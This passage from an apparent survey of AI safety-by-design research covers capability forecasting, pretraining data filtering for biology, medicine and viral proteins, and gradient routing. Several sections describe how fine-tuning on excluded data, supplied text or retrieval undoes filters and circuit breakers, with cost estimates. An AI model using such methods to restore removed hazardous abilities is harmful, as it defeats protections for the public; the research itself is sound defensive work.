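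Pachocki himself lists several weaknesses of the measure, including that nobody knows its floor, the *E* of the scaling law. He expects that near the floor, smaller improvements in perplexity will correspond to larger gains in intelligence. The unknown floor is a reason for some caution. If *E* for OpenAI's code were 0.50, a fall from 0.80 to 0.76 would close 13 percent of the remaining gap to the floor, but if *E* were 0.65, it would close 27 percent.

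Perplexity also doesn't capture changes made after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, adds a great deal of ability without lowering perplexity. Mowshowitz notes that the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have almost the same perplexity, although nearly three years separate them. GPT-5.2 is far more capable, but a developer who relied on perplexity alone would have expected the two models to have similar hazards.

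Mowshowitz also doubts that the link between perplexity and mathematical ability is necessarily causal, because almost everything about the models was improving over the same period. With so few models to compare, the figures can't separate the effect of lower perplexity from the effects of better data or better post-training.

Scores from different companies are hard to compare because companies use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Suppose one tokenizer cuts a 1,000-byte file into 250 tokens, which a model predicts with a loss of 0.80 nats per token. Another cuts the file into 200 longer tokens, which a second model predicts with a loss of 1.00. Both models have a total loss of 200 nats, so they predict the file equally well, but the first has the lower perplexity. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, suggested reporting bits per byte instead,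 which is the total loss in bits divided by the length of the text in bytes. Both models would score 0.29. Microsoft could give a comparable figure for its MAI-2 base model, 0.819, only because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had access to the same test text.

OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published graph may not correct for the change. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the graph's shape could be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, and adds that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data.

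A low perplexity does not guarantee correct predictions either. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* attributes this objection to researchers at Google DeepMind, and *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) gives mathematical reasons for it. For example, two models might each choose between two possible tokens. The first always gives the correct token a probability of 0.55, so its top choice is always right and its loss is 0.60. The second gives the correct token 0.95 nine times out of ten and 0.30 the rest of the time. It is wrong in a tenth of cases, but its loss is only 0.17, so choosing by loss would select the less accurate model.

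Differences between tokenizers do not matter to a developer comparing its own models on fixed data. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 is a much more serious problem for a forecaster, because it shows that a model can gain major abilities while its pretraining loss hardly changes.

Forecasting when a given loss will arrive is also difficult. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times faster. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computation. A scaling law for the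 old recipe could not have accounted for research that OpenAI had not yet finished.

### Forecasting one behaviour at a time

Other researchers have tried to forecast specific behaviours directly. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues tried to predict those too rare to appear in an ordinary test. Suppose one query in a million leads a model to give instructions for synthesizing a dangerous substance. A test with 1,000 queries will almost certainly miss this, but it should happen about 1,000 times on a service that handles a billion queries.

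For each test query, Jones and colleagues estimated the probability that the model would produce the unwanted output, even when that probability was tiny, so they did not need to observe the output itself. The highest probability in a sample grows predictably as the sample gets larger. They therefore fitted the upper end of the distribution of these probabilities on a small set of queries and extended it to a larger one. Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested, on behaviours that included help with dangerous chemical synthesis. The method needs a trained model, so a developer can use it to decide whether to release the model, but not how to design it.

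Snell, Wallace and colleagues came closer to the design stage in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). They took models that still scored at chance on a task and fine-tuned them on examples of it. Fine-tuning made the ability appear in weaker models, and using more examples made it appear in weaker models still. They used this pattern to estimate how strong a model would need to be to have the ability without fine-tuning. In some cases they correctly predicted whether a model trained with up to four times the computation would have it. That is useful warning for a modest increase in scale, but the range is much smaller than the factor of 10,000 over which OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss.

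Developers can also look for signs in partial checkpoints, the copies of the parameters they save during training. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, a single-author preprint, Howe (2026) used these checkpoints to forecast when induction, a simple form of in-context learning, would appear. If a text contains "Marta Okafor" and later "Marta" again, a model capable of induction predicts that "Okafor" will follow. Induction depends on an earlier component, the previous-token head, which links each token to the one before it. Howe asked whether the formation of this component could serve as an early warning of induction.

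He trained 30 small transformers with identical settings but different random starting values. Induction appeared between training steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm went off a median of 975 steps earlier, a lead of about 15 percent of the training up to that point, and it predicted almost exactly the order in which the 30 runs would develop induction. The best alarm based on the loss predicted the order just as well but gave only 50 steps of notice, when the change was already under way.

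Howe also trained models that could not develop induction, to check for false alarms. Ten learned from text without repetition, which gave them nothing to copy, and five had only one layer, while induction needs more. None set off the alarm. He then stopped adjusting the rule and tested it blind on new runs. Induction appeared within the forecast interval in 10 of 10 runs with a wider model and less repetition in the text, and in 9 of 10 runs with a new artificial language.

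Howe then looked for cases where his rule would fail. He built a language in which the previous-token head was useful for another reason, and the alarm went off in all 10 runs where induction was impossible. These false alarms stopped when he also required an early sign of the copying behaviour. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters, more than doubled the delay between the alarm and the appearance of induction. He therefore replaced the fixed delay with a ratio, predicting that induction would appear at about 1.19 times the training step of the alarm. This version passed a blind test at a new learning rate in 5 of 5 runs.

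The experiments are unusually careful, and Howe lists his failed predictions along with the successes. However, he registered his predictions in his own public repository rather than with a third party, and he studied only one simple ability in very small models. He says he has not established that the method works for frontier models, the most capable at any given time. Most dangerous capabilities have no known precursor, and a company that trains one enormous model has no set of identical runs for calibrating an alarm and no blocked runs for measuring false alarms.

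The missing precursors may be the hardest of these problems. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how models work internally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and warn that this gap may widen as models grow. Finding the precursor of a skill such as planning a cyberattack would require understanding how a model performs that skill much better than anyone does now.

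Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a method that does not depend on knowing the mechanism. They want to forecast harmful uplift, which they define as people's performance on a harmful task with a model's help divided by their performance without it. Studies with human subjects can take months, so they suggest fitting a regression that predicts the uplift from a model's scores on ordinary benchmarks:

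U ≈ β₁·BM₁ + β₂·BM₂ + … + βₙ·BMₙ

*U* is the uplift, each *BM* is a benchmark score, and each β is how much the uplift changes with that score. Developers would then run new human trials only for spot checks and for models whose forecast uplift exceeds a limit they had set. Nobody can safely ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so the trials would use harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, as an example of an acceptable match, that performance on the harmless task should explain over a quarter of the variation in performance on similar tasks, which could leave nearly three quarters unexplained.

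The regression is proposed for use on new versions of existing models. To use it before training, a developer would have to forecast the benchmark scores, and any error in those scores would carry over into the uplift forecast. A dangerous ability that the benchmarks don't measure would not affect the result.

### Expert forecasts against results

Experts can consider things that fitted curves leave out, such as a promising method that a company has not yet tried at scale. But they have both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI.

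Some people who study AI research closely expected it to speed up less than it did. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* discusses a METR investigation inside the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and thought AI's own contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. By Mowshowitz's account, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

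Other forecasts were too high. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with well-known projections of the length of task that AI can complete, including those in AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's benchmark trend implied. Naam argues that real work is messier than benchmark tasks, which tend to be clear-cut enough for a program to mark right or wrong.

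A designer therefore can't correct expert forecasts by raising them all. Greenblatt's forecast of the speed-up was too low, but the projections that Naam criticises were too high for real research tasks at OpenAI. A forecast for one kind of task is also weak evidence about a different kind, even when the same model will perform both. Finding a software flaw resembles a benchmark problem, because a program can often check the answer, while running a laboratory project over several months is more like the messier work.

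### What forecasts can tell a designer

Forecasting contributes most to the third of the four questions about a hazard, the scale at which the hazard appears. The developer has to name the ability in advance and find a score on which small models already show some progress, because there is no trend to extrapolate if they all score zero. A forecast can then cover a moderate increase in scale.

A loss forecast can give only a general warning that a model may have hazards nobody has identified. If a planned run is expected to reach a loss well below that of any model the developer has studied, new abilities are likely, even if nobody can list them. Pretraining is less likely to produce surprises when the run uses a familiar recipe and should end at a familiar loss. A developer who wants to limit general capability could use forecast loss as a rough guide and stay within the range that testers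 have already explored. This would not justify calling any particular loss safe, which is also a difficulty for Pachocki's proposal that companies agree on common perplexity limits.

Forecasts provide very little information about what causes a hazard. The loss combines the effects of all the training data, and a benchmark trend does not identify the documents or components that produced a score. Howe showed that induction in his models depended on repetition and on a second layer, but he did so by removing each of them and training again.

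Developers also have to test experimentally whether a design change removes a hazard. They can train small models with and without the change, then repeat the comparison at several sizes. If the difference holds steady or widens as the models grow, there is some reason to expect the change to work in the large run. If the difference shrinks, the larger models may be recovering the hazardous ability from what remains in their training data.

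## Data-filtering experiments: leaving hazardous material out of training

Data filtering is the most direct test of whether developers can eliminate a hazard at the design stage. They identify the hazardous material, remove the documents that contain it, and train one model on the remaining data and another on all of it. Since the two models are otherwise alike, a large difference in ability almost certainly comes from the removed documents. Researchers have run this comparison on language models and protein models, mostly using harmless or ordinary subjects in place of dangerous ones.

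### What a filter misses and what it wastes

A filter mistakenly keeps some hazardous documents and removes some harmless ones. Its recall is the share of hazardous documents it removes, and its precision is the share of removed documents that are hazardous.

Suppose a developer has 100 million documents, of which 0.1 percent are hazardous. A filter removes 95 percent of the hazardous documents and 1 percent of the harmless ones.

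| | Hazardous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 100,000 | 99,900,000 |
| Removed | 95,000 | 999,000 |
| Kept | 5,000 | 98,901,000 |

About 5,000 hazardous documents remain, and the developer has lost about 1 million harmless ones. Precision is under 9 percent, even though the filter correctly keeps about 99 percent of harmless documents, because there are nearly 1,000 of them for each hazardous one. A stricter setting might catch 99 percent of the hazardous documents but remove 5 percent of the harmless ones. That would leave 1,000 hazardous documents and remove almost 5 million harmless ones, so catching each additional hazardous document would mean losing about 1,000 more harmless ones.

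How much the remaining 5,000 matter depends on what they contain. If 20 documents describe the same method, and the filter catches each with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. Real errors tend to cluster, because a filter that misses one document in an unusual format or language will probably miss others like it. The filter would then remove every copy of some methods and leave many copies of others.

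The harmless documents removed by mistake also cluster, because they are mostly those that resemble hazardous ones. They make up one percent of the whole collection, but if all 999,000 came from a stock of 2 million biology documents, the model would lose half its biology documents.

### Deep Ignorance: the filter and the models

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested a filter of this kind on models large enough to answer questions about biology. The researchers worked at the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. A peer-reviewed version (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) reported the same main findings.

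They targeted the material behind WMDP-Bio as a proxy for real weapons knowledge, which they did not use. WMDP-Bio is a public benchmark of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote about biology close to weapons work but not itself dangerous. Whether such benchmarks predict how much a model would help someone in the real world is a separate question. The benchmark's makers had also collected 24,453 scientific papers containing this knowledge and 66,360 papers on general biology.

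The filter's first stage is a blocklist of technical terms. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract the terms from the sensitive papers and then check that each was relevant. They kept a term only if sensitive papers accounted for at least 40 percent of its appearances in the labelled collection, which left 6,178 terms. A document with fewer than two of them stays in the training data without further checks. Almost 92 percent of the roughly 410 million pretraining documents passed at this stage, and the text lookup takes almost no compute.

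In the second stage, a classifier estimates the probability that each document the blocklist selected is sensitive. The classifier is a small language model that the researchers fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents. A leaflet that tells people to cover their coughs might contain two blocked terms, but a good classifier would let it through. The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so they set the removal threshold at a probability of about 0.01.

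In tests, the blocklist alone had a recall of 98 percent and a precision of between 44 and 58 percent. But about a third of the documents in the larger test collection were sensitive, far more than on the open web. The pretraining data give a better idea of how many harmless documents the blocklist selects. It selected 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents, or about 35 million. When the researchers raised the classifier's threshold to one half, the two stages together removed only 0.94 percent of all the pretraining documents. If the classifier is roughly right, about eight in nine of the documents that the blocklist selects are harmless. A random sample of the blocked terms includes "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine".

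The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, mostly text from the web. The last 50 billion tokens contained extra scientific and question-answering material to make sure an unfiltered model would learn the sensitive biology. The researchers repeated a few documents for the filtered models so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. Building and running the filter added between 0.61 and 0.83 percent to the computation used in training.

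### Deep Ignorance: the scores

O'Brien and colleagues had to fix the benchmark before using it, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the original, compared with 25 percent for random guessing among the four options. They dropped every question that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a completion version, in which the model never sees the options together and the score depends on the probability it assigns to each answer.

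| Filter in main phase | Filter in final phase | Sensitive biology, multiple choice | Sensitive biology, completion | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Both stages | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

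On the completion version, every filtered model scored about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice version, the unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance and the best filtered model scored 9 points above chance, so about half of the advantage remained. Some of that may be general skill at taking multiple-choice tests, and some may be knowledge also found in ordinary biology material, which no filter on sensitive papers would remove.

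The general average covers a broad academic exam and three tests of common sense and reading. It fell by half a point with the blocklist alone and rose slightly with the other filters. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a short account of the work for a wider audience, concludes that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. The averages support this, but the tests barely cover the specialities in which the blocked terms occur. Even the researchers' separate biology questions were at high-school and college level, so a vaccine researcher might notice a loss that none of these tests could detect.

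### Deep Ignorance: fine-tuning and supplied text

To test how well the filter's effects would last in an open-weight model, the researchers fine-tuned their own models on about 300 million tokens of the sensitive papers, equal to less than 0.06 percent of the tokens used in the original training. All the filtered models improved, but EleutherAI reports that they stayed "noticeably worse" than the unfiltered model.

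For comparison, the researchers tried circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it starts to process a forbidden topic. A small amount of fine-tuning on the sensitive papers undid it, and so did fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which left the filtered models' scores unchanged. Someone fine-tuning a circuit-broken model for a harmless purpose could remove its safeguard by accident.

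In a later study of protein models, Maiwald and colleagues interpret the same experiment less favourably. They treat 300 million tokens as enough to restore the lost performance and estimate that such a run would cost about $50 in computation. EleutherAI's account of its own models is the better evidence on whether they had fully recovered. But the dispute matters less than it seems, because O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to fine-tune a model could continue for a few thousand more steps at little extra cost.

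They reply that good data, rather than computation, would be the scarce resource. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. This argument is reasonable for a person working alone without training in biology but much weaker for a well-funded laboratory, and it would fail for everyone if somebody published such a collection.

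Filtering was least effective when the prompt supplied the missing knowledge. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of sensitive papers. Without the abstracts, the filtered models scored close to chance. With the relevant abstract in the prompt, they did almost as well as the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking still worked in this test because it interferes with the topic wherever the information comes from, so each method partly makes up for the other's weaknesses. No combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and supplied text used together.

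A scaffold with a search tool could supply such text automatically. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find a document with a search tool could also read it without a model's help. That is true of a single clear paper, but less convincing when the model can find 30 papers, explain them to a beginner and work out which ones contradict each other.

This filter did not eliminate the hazard, if elimination means that the hazard stays absent even after someone supplies the missing information. A filtered model is like a chemical plant that no longer stores a toxic intermediate but still has the equipment to process it. Anyone who wants to misuse the model now has to provide the hazardous information themselves, which many people could not do.

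The researchers also tried teaching the model falsehoods. They had another model rewrite the sensitive papers in two versions, one with subtle errors and one with glaring errors, and mixed the results into the final phase of training. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering, and it often raised filtered models' scores on the test. The researchers suspect that even the incorrect papers taught the models enough biology vocabulary to find shortcuts in the test.

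### Filtering tokens instead of documents

If a long, useful article contains one sensitive paragraph, a document filter has to either keep that paragraph or remove the whole article. Small fragments can also teach a model a surprising amount. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, learned some French from phrases quoted in English documents.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. Models of this size were too small to show any dangerous ability, so the researchers instead tried to limit the models' medical knowledge while preserving their knowledge of biology.

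The classifier estimates whether each token is medical. It reads the text in both directions because the words on either side can show whether "virus" refers to a disease or a computer program. It should also mark whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter", not just the technical word.

They tried two ways of treating the marked tokens. In loss masking, the model still reads them as context but does not learn to predict them. Training minimises

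Σ mᵢ · (−log pᵢ)

which is the usual loss summed over the tokens, except that the weight *mᵢ* is 0 for a marked token and 1 for any other. In removal, a blank placeholder also replaces each marked token, so the model never sees it. Removal takes out more medicine but leaves gaps in the surrounding sentences.

To compare token filtering with document filtering fairly, Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models using filters of varying strictness, which removed between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens. For the same loss of performance in medicine, token filtering consistently reduced performance in biology less than document filtering did.

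They expressed the effect of scale as a slowdown. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation, a 7,000-fold slowdown. The slowdown for document filtering was about 30-fold. Both slowdowns grew with model size, which is encouraging.

However, a filtered model can keep getting better at medicine even as this factor grows. Suppose that each tenfold increase in computation leaves 0.8 of an unfiltered model's gap to the lowest possible loss on medical text, and 0.9 of a filtered model's gap. If the two models start level, the filtered one will be behind by a factor of 11 in computation after two tenfold increases and by a factor of 129 after four. A filter that works like this only delays an ability, because a filtered model could still reach any given level with enough computation.

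Rathi and Radford also tested their largest models on medical knowledge. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. In open-ended answers to common health questions, the models trained with token filtering were correct at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. One filtered model described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, the useful field closest to medicine, and had no visible effect on other sciences or the humanities.

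These results depend on accurate labels. When the researchers deliberately flipped some of their classifier's decisions, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by setting it to remove far more text. The filter then removes nearly all the medical text and much of everything else, but a large enough model can still learn the other subjects from what remains. This approach sacrifices some general ability and is practical only for developers with data and computation to spare.

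A model trained on filtered data might not recognise a dangerous question well enough to refuse it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the others. The model trained with document filtering refused other questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford explain the token-removal result by saying that it is easy to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. The filtered models were worse at telling one branch of medicine from another, so it would be hard to make them refuse only some questions within a filtered subject.

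### Viruses left out of protein and genome models

Developers of biological models can label their training data more easily than developers of language models can. Protein databases record which organism each protein came from, so a developer can leave out viral proteins without guessing from the wording of a document. These models are also much smaller than leading language models, and their developers usually release the weights.

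In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues used this advantage to test filtering at several levels of strictness. A protein language model learns from chains of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, by predicting amino acids that the developer has hidden. Biologists use it for tasks such as estimating how a mutation will affect a protein. Maiwald and colleagues followed the design of a widely used model, ESM-2, and trained versions with 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters.

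The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans. Wider filters removed proteins from all viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms such as animals, plants and fungi), then from all viruses. The widest also removed non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones. At 650 million parameters, the narrowest filter removed 0.11 percent of the database and raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102 nats. That is nearly two-thirds of the 0.161-nat increase from the widest filter, which removed 4.8 percent of the database.

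As in the medical experiment, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with size. Maiwald and colleagues measured how well each model's ranking of mutations agreed with laboratory results, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. From the smallest model to the largest, scores on viral proteins rose by 0.196 with unfiltered training, but by only 0.071 when the training data contained no viral proteins. Scores on non-viral proteins rose by about 0.23 in both cases. This is close to what a designer would want, since making the filtered models larger improved the useful ability much more than the hazardous one.

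But the decline varied widely between viruses. Most of it came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. The unfiltered models had also predicted these viruses best. On nine sets of measurements for the family that includes influenza, the largest filtered model did almost as well as the unfiltered one. A developer worried mainly about influenza would have gained very little from this filter, and could not have learned this from the overall score.

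Fine-tuning on the excluded proteins restored nearly all the lost performance. The computation required rose steeply with model size, from less than half an exaFLOP (10¹⁸ arithmetic operations) at 150 million parameters to between 14 and 24 at 3 billion. Even the highest figure amounts to less than $80 of computing time. It is also under half a percent of the computation used to train that model, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. These figures leave out the effort of finding the right data, which is small here because most of the sequences are public.

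This resistance changed with scale in opposite directions in the protein and medical models. Larger protein models needed a larger share of their original training tokens to recover, while Rathi and Radford found that larger medical models needed a smaller share. Nobody can yet forecast from small filtered models how hard it would be to undo the filter on a very large one.

Some developers have left viruses out of models that they released for general use.

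| Model | What the developers left out | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, which models genomes | Genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Unclear, with no unfiltered version to compare |
| ESM3-open, which models proteins | A large set of viral proteins | Much worse at predicting viral mutations, little change on other proteins |
| The retrained ESM-2 models | Four sets of viral proteins, from narrow to wide | Worse on viral proteins, little change on others |

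Maiwald and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Black and others, who fine-tuned Evo 2 on viral genomes that its developers had excluded from its training data. Some of the model's potentially dangerous abilities improved. Without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, however, nobody can tell how much ability the filter had removed or how much the fine-tuning restored.

In the protein experiments, the researchers trained each model only once, so chance differences between runs may account for some of the smaller effects. They also scored the models on predictions about viral proteins, and no benchmark yet connects such scores to anyone's ability to cause harm.

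### Separating hazardous knowledge from useful knowledge

In all these experiments, the researchers knew what to remove before they started. Deep Ignorance had a particular advantage because its filter was trained on the same collection of papers that the benchmark's makers used to write their questions. A developer facing a real threat would have to assemble such a collection without knowing which facts would matter, and would do worse by an unknown amount.

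Filtering works best on precise facts that appear in few places. O'Brien and colleagues contrast this with other researchers' attempts to make models safer by filtering out toxic or generally harmful text, which sometimes made the models easier to trick into bad behaviour. They speculate that rudeness, or willingness to help with a crime, does not depend on precise knowledge, so a model can pick it up from almost any text. This explanation fits the results for both kinds of filtering.

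The protein study gives some evidence that closely related knowledge can be separated. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families from the training data, the model lost capability largely within those families. Developers can therefore make precise cuts, but they have to name every family of concern. The separation was also incomplete, because some of the knowledge useful for predicting viral proteins applies to proteins in general. Fine-tuning a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins improved its predictions about viral ones, though not to the level of an unfiltered model with the same fine-tuning.

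Many hazards can't be traced to identifiable documents. A developer could remove published descriptions of attacks on software, but finding a new flaw mostly requires a thorough understanding of how programs work, which also makes a model useful to programmers. Persuasion is even harder to filter out, because advertisements, sermons, novels and ordinary arguments all contain it. In the worked example, one document in 1,000 was hazardous. If instead one in three contributes to an ability, no filter setting will remove the ability and leave a useful model. Reinforcement learning can also develop skills that no document describes, and a pretraining filter has no effect on that.

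A topic filter may miss influential material even when an ability corresponds to a clear topic. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier finds text about medicine, which is only a proxy for text that makes a model better at medicine. They suggest that developers might instead estimate how much each piece of training data contributes to an ability and remove the pieces that contribute most. This could find sources that no expert would have listed. It might also show that thousands of ordinary sources contribute a little each, in which case the developer would know that filtering cannot work. But the estimate requires a test for the ability, as a benchmark forecast does, and a model that already has some of that ability.

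Filtering can still help with some hazards that depend mainly on general skill. Making a biological weapon requires planning, troubleshooting and specialised knowledge. A developer cannot remove planning and troubleshooting without ruining the model, but someone who needs the model's help with all three may still fail if it lacks the specialised knowledge. It is uncertain how long this will hold as models improve. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that very capable models will learn a dangerous subject from the few samples that get past the filter, or from a few examples in a prompt. They expect filtering to be useful even then, because a model that has to work out the missing knowledge in writing gives monitoring systems more to detect.

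Filtering also denies hazardous knowledge to people with good reasons to use it. Developers could offer the public a filtered model and give vetted researchers a fuller one. Rathi and Radford found that most of a filter's effect develops early in training, so a developer could add the missing material back without starting again. Filtered models can still use hazardous information supplied to them as text, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running its own model could connect it to a restricted library only for trusted users. Other researchers are trying to confine hazardous knowledge to parameters that a developer can remove, so that one training run yields both versions.

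### The censorship objection

Any method that keeps a model ignorant of weapons can also let a censor keep it ignorant of a massacre. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, argue that researchers have paid too little attention to this risk. Of the methods they examine, filtering the training data requires the most computation and access but has the deepest effect, because users can often trick a model into answering a question it would otherwise refuse, but not if it never learned the answer.

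Their evidence is that this is already happening. They cite *Financial Times* reporting that Chinese AI companies begin by removing politically problematic information from their training data, using lists of forbidden keywords. The Communist Party's official newspaper has built a training dataset of approved material. Western models are affected too, though their developers never intended to censor anything. They give more restricted answers in Simplified Chinese because Chinese authorities have shaped so much of the available text.

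The reply that censors do not need this research answers only part of the objection. Keyword lists are old, and a government can simply ban a model it dislikes, as Ball and Hackemann acknowledge. But a crude keyword filter also damages a model's knowledge of everything near the forbidden subject, which is a drawback for the censor too. Token-level filtering reduces that damage, so the improvement that helps remove medicine while preserving biology could also help remove one event while preserving the rest of modern history. The weakness to supplied text limits censors too, since a filtered model can discuss a banned article that a user pastes in, although the user has to know that the article exists.

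Ball and Hackemann do not want researchers to stop, because they think models without safeguards would do serious harm. They want developers to disclose their data and methods, at least to independent auditors. They call for benchmarks that detect suppressed information and for enough competition that no single developer decides what information goes into everyone's model. Disclosure would also help with safety. EleutherAI complains that companies which report filtering their data for safety do not describe their methods, how much they removed or what effect it had. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtering code and a sample of the blocked terms but withheld the documents that the filter removed. If other developers did the same, outsiders could check what subjects a filter targets without receiving a collection of hazardous text.

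## Architecture choices: experiments and theoretical arguments

A data filter can only target subjects that someone has named. Architecture affects everything a model learns, so a structural choice might also help with hazards that nobody has listed. Researchers have proposed confining chosen knowledge to removable parameters, keeping a model's reasoning in readable text, and building systems that predict without pursuing goals. Confining knowledge still requires a list of subjects. The other two proposals do not, but they address how a model uses its abilities more than the abilities themselves.

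### Routing knowledge into removable parameters

During training, the developer's software calculates a gradient for each parameter, which is how much the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. It then moves the parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. Normally every document can change every parameter, so what a model learns about one subject ends up spread throughout the model. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed controlling which documents change which parameters. In simplified form, the change that document *i* makes to parameter *j* is

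Δθⱼ = −η · mᵢⱼ · gᵢⱼ

Here *g* is the gradient, η is the learning rate, and *m* is a mask that the developer sets. A mask of 1 gives ordinary training, and a mask of 0 stops a document from changing a parameter. The developer reserves a small group of parameters for a hazardous subject and sets the masks so that documents on that subject change only those parameters. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

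Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, aiming to remove what it had learned from stories about forests and trees, a fifth of the data. When they labelled every such story, knowledge removed by ordinary filtering was the hardest to restore by retraining. When some labels were missing, routing removed more than filtering did. But the routed model was worse at predicting other stories, more so as they routed more text.

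They attribute the advantage when labels are missing to an effect they call absorption. Training on the labelled stories builds features for the subject in the reserved parameters. Those features then help predict unlabelled stories on the same subject, which leaves less error for the other parameters to learn from. In a 303-million-parameter model, they routed only the token "California" to a single internal dimension. That dimension also became associated with "Sacramento", "Oregon" and "Texas", which they had not routed.

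A test on a model with 0.7 billion parameters came closer to a real hazard. Cloud and colleagues routed just 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "DNA", to reserved units in the first eight layers. Setting those units to zero raised the loss by 1.69 nats on sensitive biology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary educational text, so the removal did at least as much general damage as specific damage. A little fine-tuning on ordinary text repaired most of the damage. After the researchers retrained the model on two sensitive examples, the loss on sensitive papers was still 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for ordinary text. The effect was selective, but retraining on two examples is a very mild attack compared with the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used against their filtered models.

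### Text that nobody labelled

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed where the mask applies. The original method blocked the learning signal partway through the network, which disturbed other updates and still let some hazardous text change the general parameters. Shilov and colleagues let the signal pass normally and then erased the unwanted updates. They also ran the model on text known to be harmless with its reserved parameters turned off, so that it would learn to work without them.

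| Text | Parameters the model uses | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled hazardous | All | Reserved only |
| Labelled harmless | General only | General only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

To measure how much unlabelled text leaks into the general parameters, the researchers trained models on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish, some of which they had deliberately left unlabelled. They then compared the results with ordinary models that had seen known amounts of Spanish. In a 64-million-parameter model, 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens had the same effect as 965,000 Spanish tokens in ordinary training, a leakage of about 0.7 percent. A filter that misses the same text has a leakage of 100 percent by definition. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

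This test was favourable because Spanish is easy to tell apart from English and the researchers left labels off deliberately. A real classifier tends to miss the same kinds of document repeatedly, and the reserved parameters may never have developed features for those documents.

Their second experiment used labels from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, which contained its natural mistakes. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. At any level of general performance, the routed model was worse at predicting biology than two filtered models, one trained without biology articles and the other without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. The loss of general ability was equivalent to wasting 5 or 6 percent of training computation.

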